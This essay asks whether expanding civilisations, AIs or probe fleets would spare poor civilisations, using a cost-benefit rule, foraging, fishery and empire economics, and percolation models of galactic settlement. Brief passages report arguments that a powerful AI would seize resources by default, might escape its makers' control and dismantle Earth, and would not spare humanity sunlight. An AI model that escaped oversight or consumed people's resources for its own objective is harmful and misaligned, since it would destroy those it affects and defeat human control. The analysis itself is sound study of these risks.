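# Whether expanding agents would leave poor civilisations alone

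## The question and the four quantities that decide it

An expanding agent is a civilisation, an AI or a fleet of machines that keeps reaching new star systems and can act in them once it arrives. Astronomers, philosophers and AI researchers have long argued about what such an agent would do if it met a much weaker civilisation, here called the target. The target may also be poor, meaning that the matter and energy it depends on are small compared with what the agent can get elsewhere. A common view is that poverty protects the target, because an agent would not cross space to rob a civilisation that has nothing worth taking.

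Suppose a fleet of self-replicating probes, which travel to other star systems and build copies of themselves from local material, enters a system with one star, a few gas giants, an asteroid belt and a single inhabited planet. The inhabitants have cities and radio but cannot yet live beyond their planet. Everything they own, including the planet, is a tiny part of what the system contains. What does the fleet do about them?

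Much of the interest in this question comes from the Fermi paradox, the tension between the many chances for intelligent life to arise and spread and the lack of any sign of it. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that if civilisations able to spread were common and old, they or their machines should be here already. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* quotes Tipler's estimate that self-replicating probes would need between 4 million and 300 million years to search the Galaxy, which is roughly 10 billion years old. But if expanding agents leave poor targets alone, they could be common and Earth might look just as it does.

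The same question arises in the debate over what an AI with aims of its own would do to humanity, which is the poor civilisation in this case. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) sets the Hart–Tipler argument beside the claim that acquiring resources is a "basic drive" of any sufficiently powerful AI unless its makers carefully design it otherwise. Whether such an AI would at least spare Earth some sunlight is also disputed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that it would not. The two debates may concern the same machines, since *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) lists an accidental AI catastrophe among the ways aggressive expansion could begin. That paper also allows that most civilisations may prefer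 to stay at home. The few that expand would end up holding nearly all the resources, so a target's fate would depend on their conduct.

### Four outcomes

Four things could happen to the planet in the example, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from treating two of them as the same.

The fleet might never come, and whether it does depends more on the resources the journey requires than on the target's wealth. Opinions on how much the journey requires differ widely. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that interstellar expansion will probably always take a lot of resources under known physics. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that self-replicating probes could spread quickly through the whole Galaxy.

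The fleet may also come and leave the planet intact. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects successful expansion to take this form, with small, quiet machines that observe, keep archives and preserve biological information. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, describe visitors who hide among the asteroids and treat Earth as a wildlife preserve. They class these visitors as "invisible to us", together with civilisations too far away for any contact. That suits their question, which is how contact affects humanity, but it groups an agent that could take Earth and refrains with one that has never been near it. Only the restraint of an agent that is already present bears on whether poor targets are safe.

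The fleet might strip the planet. This would be exploitation, which here means taking a target's matter, energy or labour against its interest. Baum and his co-authors say the civilisation most likely to do this is a "maximally expansive" one, which spreads as fast as it sustainably can and consumes what it finds along the way. It would destroy humanity if humanity got in the way, even if it felt no hostility.

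Finally, the fleet might destroy the inhabitants and use nothing. This would be a pre-emptive strike, an attack made to prevent a feared future attack. Since the attacker expects no material gain, having nothing worth stealing would not protect Earth.

Baum and colleagues class runaway probes and an "unfriendly" AI, one that has escaped its makers' control, as unintentional harm. The makers don't intend the harm, but the machine takes the planet apart in pursuit of whatever objective it has, which for the target is exploitation. So the calculation that matters is the one made by the agent that reaches the target, whatever its distant builders may have wanted.

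### The rule

Four quantities determine what happens to the planet once the fleet has arrived. Each measures, on the same scale, how much something advances the agent's goals.

- R is the value of the resources the agent would recover.
- S is the safety it would gain by removing the target.
- C is the added cost of acting against the target.
- K is the value to the agent of the target intact.

The agent exploits the target when R + S exceeds C + K. It destroys the target without extracting anything when S exceeds the cost of the strike plus K. Both thresholds include K because an agent that removes a civilisation loses whatever that civilisation was worth to it alive.

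R is rarely zero. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why advanced civilisations might be dormant, assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. For example, an agent that wants happy minds can make more of them, and one that wants knowledge can store and process more of it. K can come from trade, scientific curiosity or moral regard. S covers more than self-defence, since an agent might remove a target to protect third parties.

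With small invented numbers the rule works like this:

| Situation | R | S | C | K | R + S | C + K | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting is expensive | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | Leaves the target alone |
| Acting becomes cheap | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | Takes the target |
| Acting is cheap, but the agent values the target | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | Spares the target |
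| Acting is expensive, but the agent fears the target | 5 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 8 | Attacks |

The target is equally poor in every row. R stays at 5 throughout, and the outcome still changes each time.

The last row of the table shows that the agent attacks, but not whether it also collects the resources. Exploiting the target leaves the agent 7 ahead (15 less 8). If striking without extracting costs 2, it leaves the agent 8 ahead, so the agent destroys the planet and takes nothing. If the strike costs 4, the gain from striking alone falls to 6, and the agent does better to stay and extract. In general, the agent extracts after a strike only where R exceeds the extra cost of extracting. In both cases the agent attacks out of fear, since resources worth 5 could not justify a cost of 8.

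### Four positions, one quantity each

The main answers to the question differ over which quantity dominates. The view that poor targets are not worth the effort is a claim that C exceeds R. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013), which applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to interstellar conflict, calls one planet a "trivial advantage" to a civilisation that can already live in space. The paper also touches on the other quantities. Destroying a species that cannot harm the attacker does nothing for the attacker's security, so S is zero. Trade could benefit both sides, so K is positive. Survivors and witnesses might later strike back, which adds to C. Korhonen's target is safe because all four quantities favour leaving it alone, so a reader who doubts any one of them would have to weigh them again.

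*Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent 2011) questions whether C is high enough to protect poor civilisations. Its section "Interstellar conquest isn't worth it" sets out the argument that a civilisation advanced enough to threaten us would have no use for Earth's meagre resources. Kent replies that great empires do take an interest in small and unpromising territories, often because their technology lets them do so with few people. He suggests that even if Earth weren't worth a battle fleet, it might be worth the time of three bored alien undergraduates with borrowed laboratory equipment who want a holiday project that pays a little. His argument holds even if Earth is poor, provided C falls faster than R. This is the position that automation makes even poor targets profitable.

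Even if C is tiny, the target would survive if K exceeded R + S − C. For a poor target that poses no threat, this is at most R, which is small by definition, so K need not be large. People disagree about whether K would be small or exactly zero. But a positive K is not always enough. Baum and his co-authors describe an agent with impartial ethics that values lives wherever they occur, and they point out that it might still destroy humanity if it could support more lives with humanity's resources. Such an agent would value humanity, but it would value the resources more, so R would be larger than K.

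*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) is among the works that defend the remaining position, which rests on S. Under this position, poverty does not protect a target, because S does not depend on R. The target's best chance of being left alone is to be harmless as well, and to appear likely to remain so.

### Which costs count

C is the quantity that people most often misjudge, because several different costs go under the one name.

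Fixed costs are those the agent pays once, however many targets it reaches, such as designing the probe or building the first factory. Marginal cost is the cost of adding one more target, given what the agent has already built. The fixed cost can be enormous even when the marginal cost is trivial. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would gather within hours. Launching one probe a year would cover the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years. If each probe that arrives builds two or three more, their number reaches between a million and a billion within a few million years. Ivliev concludes that once a civilisation has a self-extending industry in space, the marginal cost of filling a region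 with probes is "vanishing" relative to the civilisation's means.

This result is strong evidence about reaching a planet but much weaker evidence about taking it, because a 10-kilogram machine that can watch a planet isn't equipped to dismantle one. The fleet would first have to build industry there, and the inhabitants may resist. In *Against the Empire*, costs rise exponentially where an expanding civilisation meets active opposition. C therefore includes whatever is needed to overcome the target, and lightweight probes do not by themselves make that amount small.

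A fleet that enters a system for its star and asteroids has already made the journey, so taking the inhabited planet as well requires little extra effort. This weakens the argument that nobody would travel so far for so little. That argument applies only to an agent that would make the trip for the planet alone, and an expanding agent by definition keeps making such trips anyway.

Opportunity cost is what the agent gives up elsewhere by spending time or resources on this target. Korhonen relies on it in observing that the inner planets of an inhabited system may be less attractive than its asteroid belts and gas giants. In the first row of the table, C is 8. If only 0.5 of this is direct outlay, the other 7.5 is what the same machines would have earned on the asteroids, and the agent leaves the planet alone. Once the agent has put every asteroid to work, there is no better use for the machines,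 so the 7.5 disappears. C falls to 0.5 and the agent takes the planet, although neither its technology nor the target has changed.

Reassuring arguments often show that something is uneconomic now, but not that it always will be. *financial returns of interstellar* (2018) makes this point about humanity's own prospects. Settling other planets is very expensive today and brings few benefits, and advanced robots would at first earn more on Earth. But as energy use approaches what the Earth can supply, resources elsewhere become relatively more attractive, eventually including those in other star systems. A probe that built a Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors around a star that captures most of its light, could eventually harvest some 10²⁵ times the energy spent on its trip.

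Patience also matters, because R is the value today of a return that may arrive much later. The essay's table shows that a return 500 years away is worth about a four-millionth of its face value at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, but about 61 per cent at 0.1 per cent. An impatient agent and a patient one could therefore disagree about whether a planet is worth pursuing, even at the same distance from it. The impatient one may also change its mind once its machines are in the system and the wait is short.

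A target is permanently safe only under stricter conditions. Taking it might directly use more resources than the agent would gain, even if the agent's machines had nothing else to do. K might stay high enough for as long as the agent lasts. Or the agent might stop wanting more, which Baum and colleagues think is likely for long-lived civilisations that have learned to manage their resources. Such an agent may not need to consume anyone else's world, but it is also the least likely to send the fleet in the first place.

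## The case that poor targets are left because they do not pay

Even an unkind agent that wants everything within reach could leave a poor target alone, because it has a limited number of machines and would gain more by using them elsewhere. Korhonen's remark that one planet is a trivial gain to a spacefaring civilisation is an informal version of this argument. More exact versions come from ecology and economics, where researchers wanted to know why predators ignore some of their prey, why fishing fleets stop before catching every fish and why empires have borders.

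### Why a predator ignores some of its prey

In 1966 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka asked how an animal should choose among the foods it comes across. A field grew from this work, and one of its theorems is that animals eat fewer kinds of food when food is abundant and more kinds when it is scarce. Pianka later called this theorem "exceedingly robust" in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

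That theorem rests on the standard model that Stephens and Krebs (1986) set out in *Foraging Theory* and Green (1989) restates in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*. An animal searches at random, finds one item of food at a time, and either eats it or goes on searching. It recognises each item immediately and cannot search while eating. It aims to gain as much energy per unit of time as it can over the long run.

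Three numbers describe each type of food. The energy in one item is e. The handling time, h, is how long the animal needs to catch and eat an item. The encounter rate, λ, is how many items the animal meets per unit of searching time. Ecologists use "handling" loosely, and the textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* extends it to plants growing into rich soil and fungi releasing enzymes. The time that machines spend dismantling a planet can reasonably count as handling time too.

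Call the richer type 1 and the poorer type 2, and suppose the animal eats only the richer type. In one unit of searching it meets λ1 items, which give it λ1e1 of energy and take λ1h1 to handle. The search and the handling together take 1 + λ1h1, so its rate of gain is:

λ1e1 / (1 + λ1h1)

If the animal eats the poorer type as well, the rate becomes:

(λ1e1 + λ2e2) / (1 + λ1h1 + λ2h2)

Each poor item adds e2 to the energy and h2 to the time. It raises the animal's average only if e2/h2 is higher than the average the animal already had, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. So the animal should skip the poorer type whenever:

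λ1e1 / (1 + λ1h1) > e2/h2

Suppose a rich item holds 100 units of energy and takes 10 units of time to handle, and the animal meets 0.1 of them per unit of search time. If it takes only rich items, it gains 10/2, or 5, units of energy per unit of time, so it should skip anything that yields less than 5 per unit of handling time. If rich items become ten times rarer, this cut-off falls to 1/1.1, or about 0.9. A poor item that holds 20 units of energy and also takes 10 units of time to handle yields 2 per unit of time, so the animal should skip it before the change and take it afterwards. In the table, the animal meets 0.5 poor items per unit of search time.

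| Rich items met per unit of searching | Rate of gain from rich items only | Rate of gain from both types | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.9 | Skip the poor items |
| 0.025 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Take both |

The poor items are identical in every row, and only the supply of rich ones changes. In the rule for expanding agents, the opportunity cost is part of C and equals the cut-off multiplied by the handling time. It is 50 in the top row, far more than the 20 a poor item holds, and about 9 in the bottom row.

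The encounter rate for the poorer type, λ2, does not appear in the rule. *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior* (Cressman, Křivan and colleagues, 2014) derives the same result from a decision tree and notes that the threshold depends only on the chance of meeting the more profitable prey. An animal surrounded by poor food should ignore all of it while rich food is common enough. By the same reasoning, an agent would have no more reason to target poor civilisations in a galaxy with many of them than in a galaxy with a few.

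But a target counts as poor here only if it yields little per unit of handling time, so being small doesn't by itself make it safe. An item that holds 1 unit of energy and takes 0.15 units of time to handle yields about 6.7 per unit of time, and the animal should take it even in the top row. A planet with a hundredth of a gas giant's useful matter would be safe from this kind of agent only if it took much more than a hundredth as long to dismantle.

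Studies of real animals partly support the rule. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, found that a species of mantid behaved as his version of the model predicted, although he warned that energetic efficiency might be only one of several explanations. Stephens (1990), in a review also called *Foraging Theory*, gives a mixed verdict on the wider literature. He and Krebs had tabulated 125 studies of foraging models and found only 11 clear quantitative matches, although about 64 per cent of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions. The broad preference for more profitable prey had much stronger support, and even a severe critic counted evidence for it in over 75 per cent of the relevant studies.

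The all-or-nothing prediction was the one that failed consistently. Animals sometimes take food that they should always skip, and Stephens notes that a little variability in choice is enough to produce this. Even rare exceptions would matter to a planet that many fleets pass. If each fleet had a 1 per cent chance of taking a planet it should skip, the planet would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them. A well-built machine might choose more consistently than a bird, but it could still misjudge what a planet holds.

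### Long journeys and thorough visits

The prey model suits an agent that meets targets one at a time and moves on. The fleet in the opening example finds many resources in one system and has to decide when to leave. Charnov also worked on this problem, and Green describes his answer, the marginal value theorem. A forager finds less and less as a patch empties. It should leave when its rate of gain falls to the best average rate it can achieve across the whole habitat, including travel time.

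Suppose a fleet that has worked in a system for t years has gained 10√t in total, so that each year brings less than the one before. If the journey between systems takes T years, the average gain per year is 10√t / (t + T), which is highest when t equals T. The fleet should therefore work in each system for as long as it travelled to get there. It leaves when the yield has dropped to 0.5 a year if journeys take 100 years, and to 0.05 a year if they take 10,000. An inhabited planet that would yield 0.2 a year therefore survives when journeys take 100 years, but not when they take 10,000.

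The prediction that longer travel leads to longer stays is among the best supported in behavioural ecology. Stephens knew of only two studies that disagreed with it, and he thought it might be the most general empirical trend to come out of two decades of modelling in the field. So although the distance between stars may discourage a special trip to a poor planet, it also gives a fleet that came for something else a reason to stay longer and take more.

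### Where a fishing fleet stops

Unlike foraging theory, which deals with a single forager, the standard model of fishing deals with many competitors. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace the model to a puzzle about poor fishermen studied by the Canadian economist Scott Gordon. In 1951 he surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, where the number of fishermen and lobster traps had risen substantially but the catch had not grown for years. In 1953 he explained why. Nobody owned the fishing grounds, and each newcomer considered only the average catch he could expect, so fishermen kept joining until the average catch only just covered the cost of fishing and nobody made a profit. Gordon put the argument into algebra in 1954, and in 1957 the biologist Milner Schaefer added an account of how fish populations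 grow.

The stopping point of what economists now call the Gordon–Schaefer model takes only a few steps to derive. Let x be the stock of fish, and let q be the share of it that one unit of fishing effort catches. One unit of effort then brings in qx fish, which sell at a price p and earn pqx. The effort costs c. Boats join while pqx is greater than c and leave when it is less, so fishing settles where the two are equal, at a stock of:

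x = c/(pq)

With a price of 10, a q of 0.01 and a cost of 2 per unit of effort, fishing stops when 20 units of fish remain. If that cost falls a hundredfold, fishing stops at 0.2 units. From an original stock of 100, the fleet leaves a fifth in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

The remaining fish survive because scarcity makes them expensive to catch. At the original cost, each unit of fish costs 2 to catch when there are 100 in the sea, 10 when there are 20 and 100 when there are 2. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) shows that if the catch per worker falls towards zero as the stock disappears, there is always some level below which harvesting doesn't pay, even for a species that breeds very slowly. But Sinn notes that this assumption suits fish scattered across an ocean better than species that gather together, such as the Peruvian anchovy, where the catch per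 worker may stay high until the last fish.

An inhabited planet is more like the anchovy, because it follows a predictable orbit around a visible star and doesn't become harder to find as the agent consumes other planets. Under the model, planets are therefore much less protected than scattered fish, unless the last ones take more resources to exploit for some reason other than searching. Distance could be such a reason for an agent that sends everything from one home base, but less so for an agent that builds a new base wherever it arrives.

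A species can still go extinct after fishing stops, because many populations die out once they fall below a minimum viable size. If a species needs 30 units to sustain itself and fishing becomes unprofitable at 20, the last 20 will die without anyone catching them. Sinn says a species can go extinct this way even when the final fish would be infinitely expensive to catch. Civilisations have minimum needs too, and an agent that decided a planet's rock wasn't worth digging up could still take the sunlight its inhabitants need.

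### What a sole owner would do

Gordon's fishermen overfish because they compete. A single owner who wanted the largest steady profit would stop depleting the stock much sooner. If the sea can hold 100 units of fish and the stock grows along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, the owner in the example above would keep 60 units in the sea, while competing boats would leave 20. Each fish costs less to catch when the stock is larger, and a single owner keeps that saving instead of losing it to other boats.

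*On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* points out that Gordon's model leaves out time and investment, so it may not show that a lone expanding agent would be careful. The mathematician Colin Clark corrected this, and in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) he asked when an owner would earn the most by killing every animal.

Suppose a stock of fish is worth 1,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year. An owner who takes only the growth earns 20 a year for ever. Selling the whole stock and investing the money at 5 per cent earns 50 a year, so an owner interested only in money sells. Extinction tends to pay when the owner's discount rate is higher than the fastest rate at which the species can grow, and the price exceeds the cost of catching even the last animal. If catching the last animals costs more than they sell for, the owner stops while some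 of the stock remains, for the reason Sinn gives.

Clark's owner keeps animals alive because they breed. Most of what an expanding agent might want from a planet, such as rock and metal, does not grow. An agent with any positive discount rate would rather have these materials now than later, provided that they are worth extracting and its machines have no better use. But the civilisation itself may grow, which gives the agent a reason to wait. If the civilisation's usable wealth rises by 3 per cent a year and the agent discounts the future at 1 per cent, the agent gains by leaving the civilisation to grow and taking it later.

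Later work suggests that an owner has even less reason to protect small stocks. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when benefits are not proportional to the harvest, a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that even at a low discount rate, an owner may do best by wiping out a stock just above its minimum viable size. Such a stock grows so slowly at first that an immediate profit is worth more than waiting a very long time for a worthwhile harvest.

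In these models, the owner destroys a small stock and looks after a large one, which is the reverse of the common view that having little keeps a target safe. Cropper notes, however, that if the owner must pay a large fixed cost whenever it fishes, such as the cost of locating the fish, then driving the stock below its viable minimum may not be profitable. A poor planet would benefit in the same way if an agent had to build something expensive for that planet alone.

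### Where an empire puts its border

Fish do not govern themselves or defend a territory. The economist Ronald Findlay's model of empires is closer to the case of an inhabited planet, because the land an empire takes usually has people on it. *Towards A Model of Territorial Expansion and the Limits of Empire* treats territory as something an empire can extend little by little. The empire stops expanding when the marginal return on land (what one more piece brings in) equals the marginal cost of holding it.

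An example with invented numbers shows why an empire would stop expanding. Suppose it adds provinces in order of distance from the capital. The first province brings in 22 and each later one brings in 2 less than the one before, because the same number of workers has to farm more land. The first costs 2 to hold and each later one costs 2 more, because soldiers and supplies have to travel farther. The sixth province brings in 12 and costs 12. The seventh would bring in 10 and cost 14, so the empire stops at the sixth.

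The seventh province has some value, and an empire that could hold it for 9 would take it. If better roads halved holding costs, the border would move out to the eighth province. If the workforce also grew with the territory, so that each province brought in 24 no matter how many the empire already had, the border would move to the twenty-fourth. If each province also paid for its own garrison at a constant cost of 2, the empire would have no economic reason to stop expanding.

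An empire does not always have to fight to expand. *Annexation or Conquest* models a choice between annexation without coercion, annexation under threat and attempted conquest. The choice depends partly on the gains from expansion, the relative strength of the empire's army and the cost of sending it. A weak target that gives in to a threat saves the empire the expense of a war, so the empire may annex it even though it has little to offer. The empire might also want a poor province as a base for reaching richer ones, in which case the province is worth more than its own harvest.

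### The conditions behind the result

In each of these models, the agent stops while there is still something left to take, so an agent with unlimited appetite does not necessarily consume everything it meets. Whether this result applies to an expanding agent depends on four conditions.

The argument for leaving poor targets alone requires that the agent have limited handling capacity. A predator can eat only one item at a time, so eating a poor item takes time it could spend on a rich one. A fleet that can leave some machines at a poor target and send others ahead gives up much less, especially if the machines left behind can copy themselves.

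The argument also depends on costs rising as the agent takes more. The fishing fleet's costs rise as fish become scarce, and the empire's rise as its borders become more remote. Neither reason applies as strongly to an agent that knows where every planet is and builds its factories locally. Resistance could raise its costs instead, because once it had taken the defenceless targets, only those that fight back would remain.

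This argument holds only while richer targets are still available. When λ1, the rate at which an animal encounters richer prey, falls to zero, the cut-off for accepting poorer prey also falls to zero, and the animal should accept any prey that yields more energy than the animal uses to get it.

The last condition is the absence of rivals. In the fishery example, competition cut the surviving stock from 60 to 20. Competition also makes waiting less attractive, because a rival may take a growing civilisation that an agent has left for later. Rivals use up the rich targets faster too. Green recalls MacArthur's point that predators become less selective as prey becomes scarcer, so competitors hunt more of the same prey and compete more strongly. Several agents expanding through one region would therefore start taking poor targets sooner than a single agent would.

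### Last in the queue

An agent might leave a target alone for either of two reasons, and the two cases look the same from the outside. It might have better targets to take first, which is postponed neglect, or it might have no use for the target even once every better one is gone, which is permanent neglect. In the foraging model, any neglect of an item with positive net energy is only postponed. An item that takes more energy to handle than it contains will never enter the diet, however hungry the animal becomes.

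How long a postponement lasts depends mainly on how fast the agent's consumption grows. Suppose the richer resources in its region are renewable, like starlight, and the agent now uses one millionth of the yearly supply. If its use doubles every century, it will use the whole supply after 20 doublings, or about 2,000 years. Starting from a billionth instead adds only about 1,000 years.

Reaching new star systems doesn't extend the wait indefinitely. If an agent spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time, so its supply of resources grows about eightfold between its 10,000th and 20,000th year. Consumption that doubled every century would double a hundred times over the same period. The new systems are also at the frontier, which keeps getting farther from the machines that stayed behind. For those machines, the nearest unused resource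 may be the planet that the fleet skipped when it arrived.

Being a poor target protects a planet only until the agent has used up the better ones. An agent whose consumption levels off could leave the planet alone for far longer, so the argument does not show that every target will eventually be taken. Korhonen expects interstellar civilisations to have ample space for at least thousands of years, which would be a long delay but not permanent protection.

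A delay can still help the target a great deal, because it might use the time to spread to other worlds, learn to defend itself or become more useful to the agent intact. It will probably also become richer, which raises its rank among the agent's targets. In the numerical example, a target that holds 20 units and takes 10 to handle is safe while the cut-off is 5. If it grows until it holds 60, it yields 6 per unit of handling time, and the agent takes it even though rich targets are as common as before. If the target also becomes harder to overcome, so that handling it takes 20, the yield is only 3 and the agent still passes it by. A growing target therefore stays safe only if the difficulty of taking it keeps pace with its wealth.

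## Models of interstellar settlement that leave systems untouched

The foraging and fishing models begin with an agent that has found a target and must decide whether to take it. Astronomers and physicists have also built models in which an expansion never reaches some systems, or reaches them very late. Most of these were built to explain the Fermi paradox, so they address why nobody has come to Earth and rarely what a visitor would do here. A target in a system that the expansion doesn't reach survives, but often for reasons that would protect a rich system just as well.

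### Colonies that stay at home

Landis (1993) presented the best-known of these models at a NASA conference. It uses percolation theory, which describes how a liquid seeps through porous rock. In the model, ships have a limited range, so each colony can settle only its nearest neighbours. Messages between stars take years, so each colony soon develops its own culture. Some of these cultures start further colonies, and the others never do.

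Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, explains that two numbers decide the result. P is the chance that a new colony is one that expands, which Landis set at 1/3. N is the number of neighbours within reach. Landis thought about five was realistic, but his worked example uses a cubic grid in which every star has six. When P is below a critical value, every expansion eventually stops because colonies that don't expand surround all those that would. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) gives the critical value as about 0.312 for the cubic grid.

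Landis's value for P, 1/3, is only just above that. An expansion could still fail early by bad luck, since there is a (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent, chance that none of the home world's six neighbours sends out colonists. Otherwise it may go on indefinitely and leave pockets that nobody ever visits. The smallest pocket is a single star with no neighbour that sends out colonists. For a star with N neighbours, the chance of this is (1 − P)ᴺ, again about 9 per cent with six neighbours. If P were 0.9, it would be one in a million. Longer journeys also make unvisited pockets rarer. In a version by Hair and Hedman, colonists can also move diagonally, so a star has up to 26 neighbours, and with P at 1/3 the chance drops to about one in 38,000.

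This calculation does not include a star's value, so a system full of useful metal is as likely to end up in an unsettled pocket as a barren one. Poverty could matter indirectly if colonies in poor regions were less likely to have the means to expand, but then a system would be protected by its neighbours' poverty rather than its own.

Value can play a larger part in a variant called invasion percolation. In its standard form, each site has a random number for how hard it is to enter, and the growing cluster always moves into the easiest site next to it. *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi, 2018) uses a generalised version to produce a civilisation that spans the Galaxy but grows slowly and leaves large voids. If the number measured how little a system offers for the effort of reaching it, poor systems would be left in the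 voids. But as with the predator's choice, this ranking only affects the order in which sites are taken, so in a galaxy with a finite number of sites the poor systems would still be settled eventually.

Some regions could still go unvisited for a very long time. In an earlier paper, *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, Kinouchi drew on processes in which unvisited regions disappear as a power of time instead of exponentially. If the unvisited share of the Galaxy halved every 10 million years, about 0.1 per cent would remain after 100 million. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of time, the share at 100 million years would still be about a third of what it was at 10 million. Kinouchi compares humanity to a lost tribe unaware of the global civilisation around it.

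Wiley's main criticism of Landis's model is that it assumes colonies that stay at home last for ever and never change their minds. He ran it again with P still at 1/3 and gave each colony a lifetime of 20 time steps. Whenever a colony in the surrounding shell died, the expanders trapped behind it could get out, and they went on to fill the grid. They also filled it when colonies did not die but each had a 1 per cent chance per step of switching between expanding and staying at home. He concludes that any chance of switching, however small, will eventually open every site. The permanent gaps in Landis's model therefore require cultures that neither die out nor change, which seems a lot to assume over millions of years.

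### Settlements that die out

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, found that the motion of stars would also close gaps caused by probes' short range. Most earlier models kept the stars still, but stars near the Sun drift at about 30 kilometres a second relative to one another. A colony with no new star in range can therefore wait for one to come past. Even if the probes are very slow, the fastest stars carry settlements across the Galaxy within about 300 million years.

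Gaps return in their model because settlements die. Let X be the share of settleable systems that are occupied at a given time, T_l the average wait before a settlement can launch a probe to another settleable system, and T_s the average life of a settlement. X changes at the rate:

X(1 − X)/T_l − X/T_s

The first part counts new settlements, which can succeed only in the fraction 1 − X of systems that are empty. The second part counts deaths. The two balance when:

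X = 1 − T_l/T_s

This table shows the formula's results, assuming a wait of 200,000 years between launches. The last column is the average time a system stays empty between settlements, T_l/X.

| Average life of a settlement (years) | Share of settleable systems occupied | Average time empty (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 210,000 | 5% | 4.2 million |
| 250,000 | 20% | 1 million |
| 400,000 | 50% | 400,000 |
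| 2,000,000 | 90% | 222,000 |

A galaxy is mostly empty only if its settlements last just a little longer than they need to reproduce once. There is no obvious reason for these two times to be so close, and if settlements last ten times as long as they need to reproduce, nearly all systems are full.

An empty system in this model has usually been occupied before. In the row where half the systems are occupied, each one alternates between 400,000 years empty and 400,000 years occupied, so a planet as old as Earth would have had more than 5,000 sets of settlers. An empty period helps a civilisation that arises and matures within it, but offers no protection when the next settlers arrive.

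In the simulations, clusters of settlements could also survive in conditions where the formula predicts that all settlements die out. In one run, settlements lived for 125,000 years but waited an average of 210,000 to launch. Clusters still survived wherever settleable stars happened to be close together, because neighbours kept resettling one another. Large empty regions surrounded the clusters. In a run with a few lasting clusters of this kind, a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without settlers.

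Clusters and voids form only if settleable systems are rare. The paper takes its title from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which settlers cannot live on a planet that looks habitable. The researchers suggest that local biology might be incompatible with the settlers' own, or that settlers might choose not to disturb a world with life. In the rule for expanding agents, incompatible biology raises C and a wish not to disturb life raises K, so neither reason depends on the target having little to take.

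Machines that build from asteroids could settle far more systems than living settlers could. On the paper's figures for stars near the Sun, probes with a range of 10 light years can reach nearly every settleable system once about 38 per cent of all systems are settleable. With a range of 20 light years, about 5 per cent is enough. In this model, biological settlers are therefore much more likely to leave a system untouched than the fleet in the opening example is.

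### Civilisations that want something else

In other proposals, settlers leave systems alone because they prefer to go elsewhere or to stop expanding. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Thomas Fauchez suggest that long-lived civilisations would settle around stars of lower mass than the Sun, which burn for much longer, and would pass by stars like ours because they have little value as permanent homes.

But a different aim would reverse the ranking. As *That is not dead which can eternal lie* notes, the total energy a star emits over its life is roughly proportional to its mass, and bright stars emit theirs sooner. A star with half the Sun's mass provides about half the energy, spread over a much longer time. An agent that wants somewhere to live for as long as possible should choose the small star, while one that can store energy, or is in a hurry, should choose the Sun. A civilisation living around a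 small star could also send machines to mine a larger one nearby.

Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed a limit on growth itself in 2009. They argued that civilisations which expand too fast may collapse, so that those that survive expand slowly or not at all. Wiley discusses this beside a calculation by McInnes that shows how fast growth runs into trouble. If a population grows by a fraction g a year and its density is to stay the same, its volume must grow at the same rate, so its radius r must grow by gr/3 a year. Once that exceeds the highest speed v at which it can spread, crowding begins. This happens at a radius of:

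r = 3v/g

With growth of 1 per cent a year, the limit is 300 light years for a civilisation that spreads at the speed of light. Wiley considers 5 per cent of light speed more realistic, which reduces the limit to 15 light years, a region with only 52 stars. A population that started on one planet would fill that region in about 7,000 years and would then have to slow its growth or face collapse.

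If the expanding civilisation collapses, every system outside the limit survives, rich or poor. Poor systems inside the limit are in more danger than before, because the richer ones are running out. Wiley also doubts that rapid expanders always collapse. He observes that expansionist societies on Earth spread over much of the planet without burning out first, and that population growth now appears to be levelling off. McInnes himself considered a civilisation that grows freely at its frontier and restrains its growth in the interior. Such a civilisation would fill the Galaxy in a few million years.

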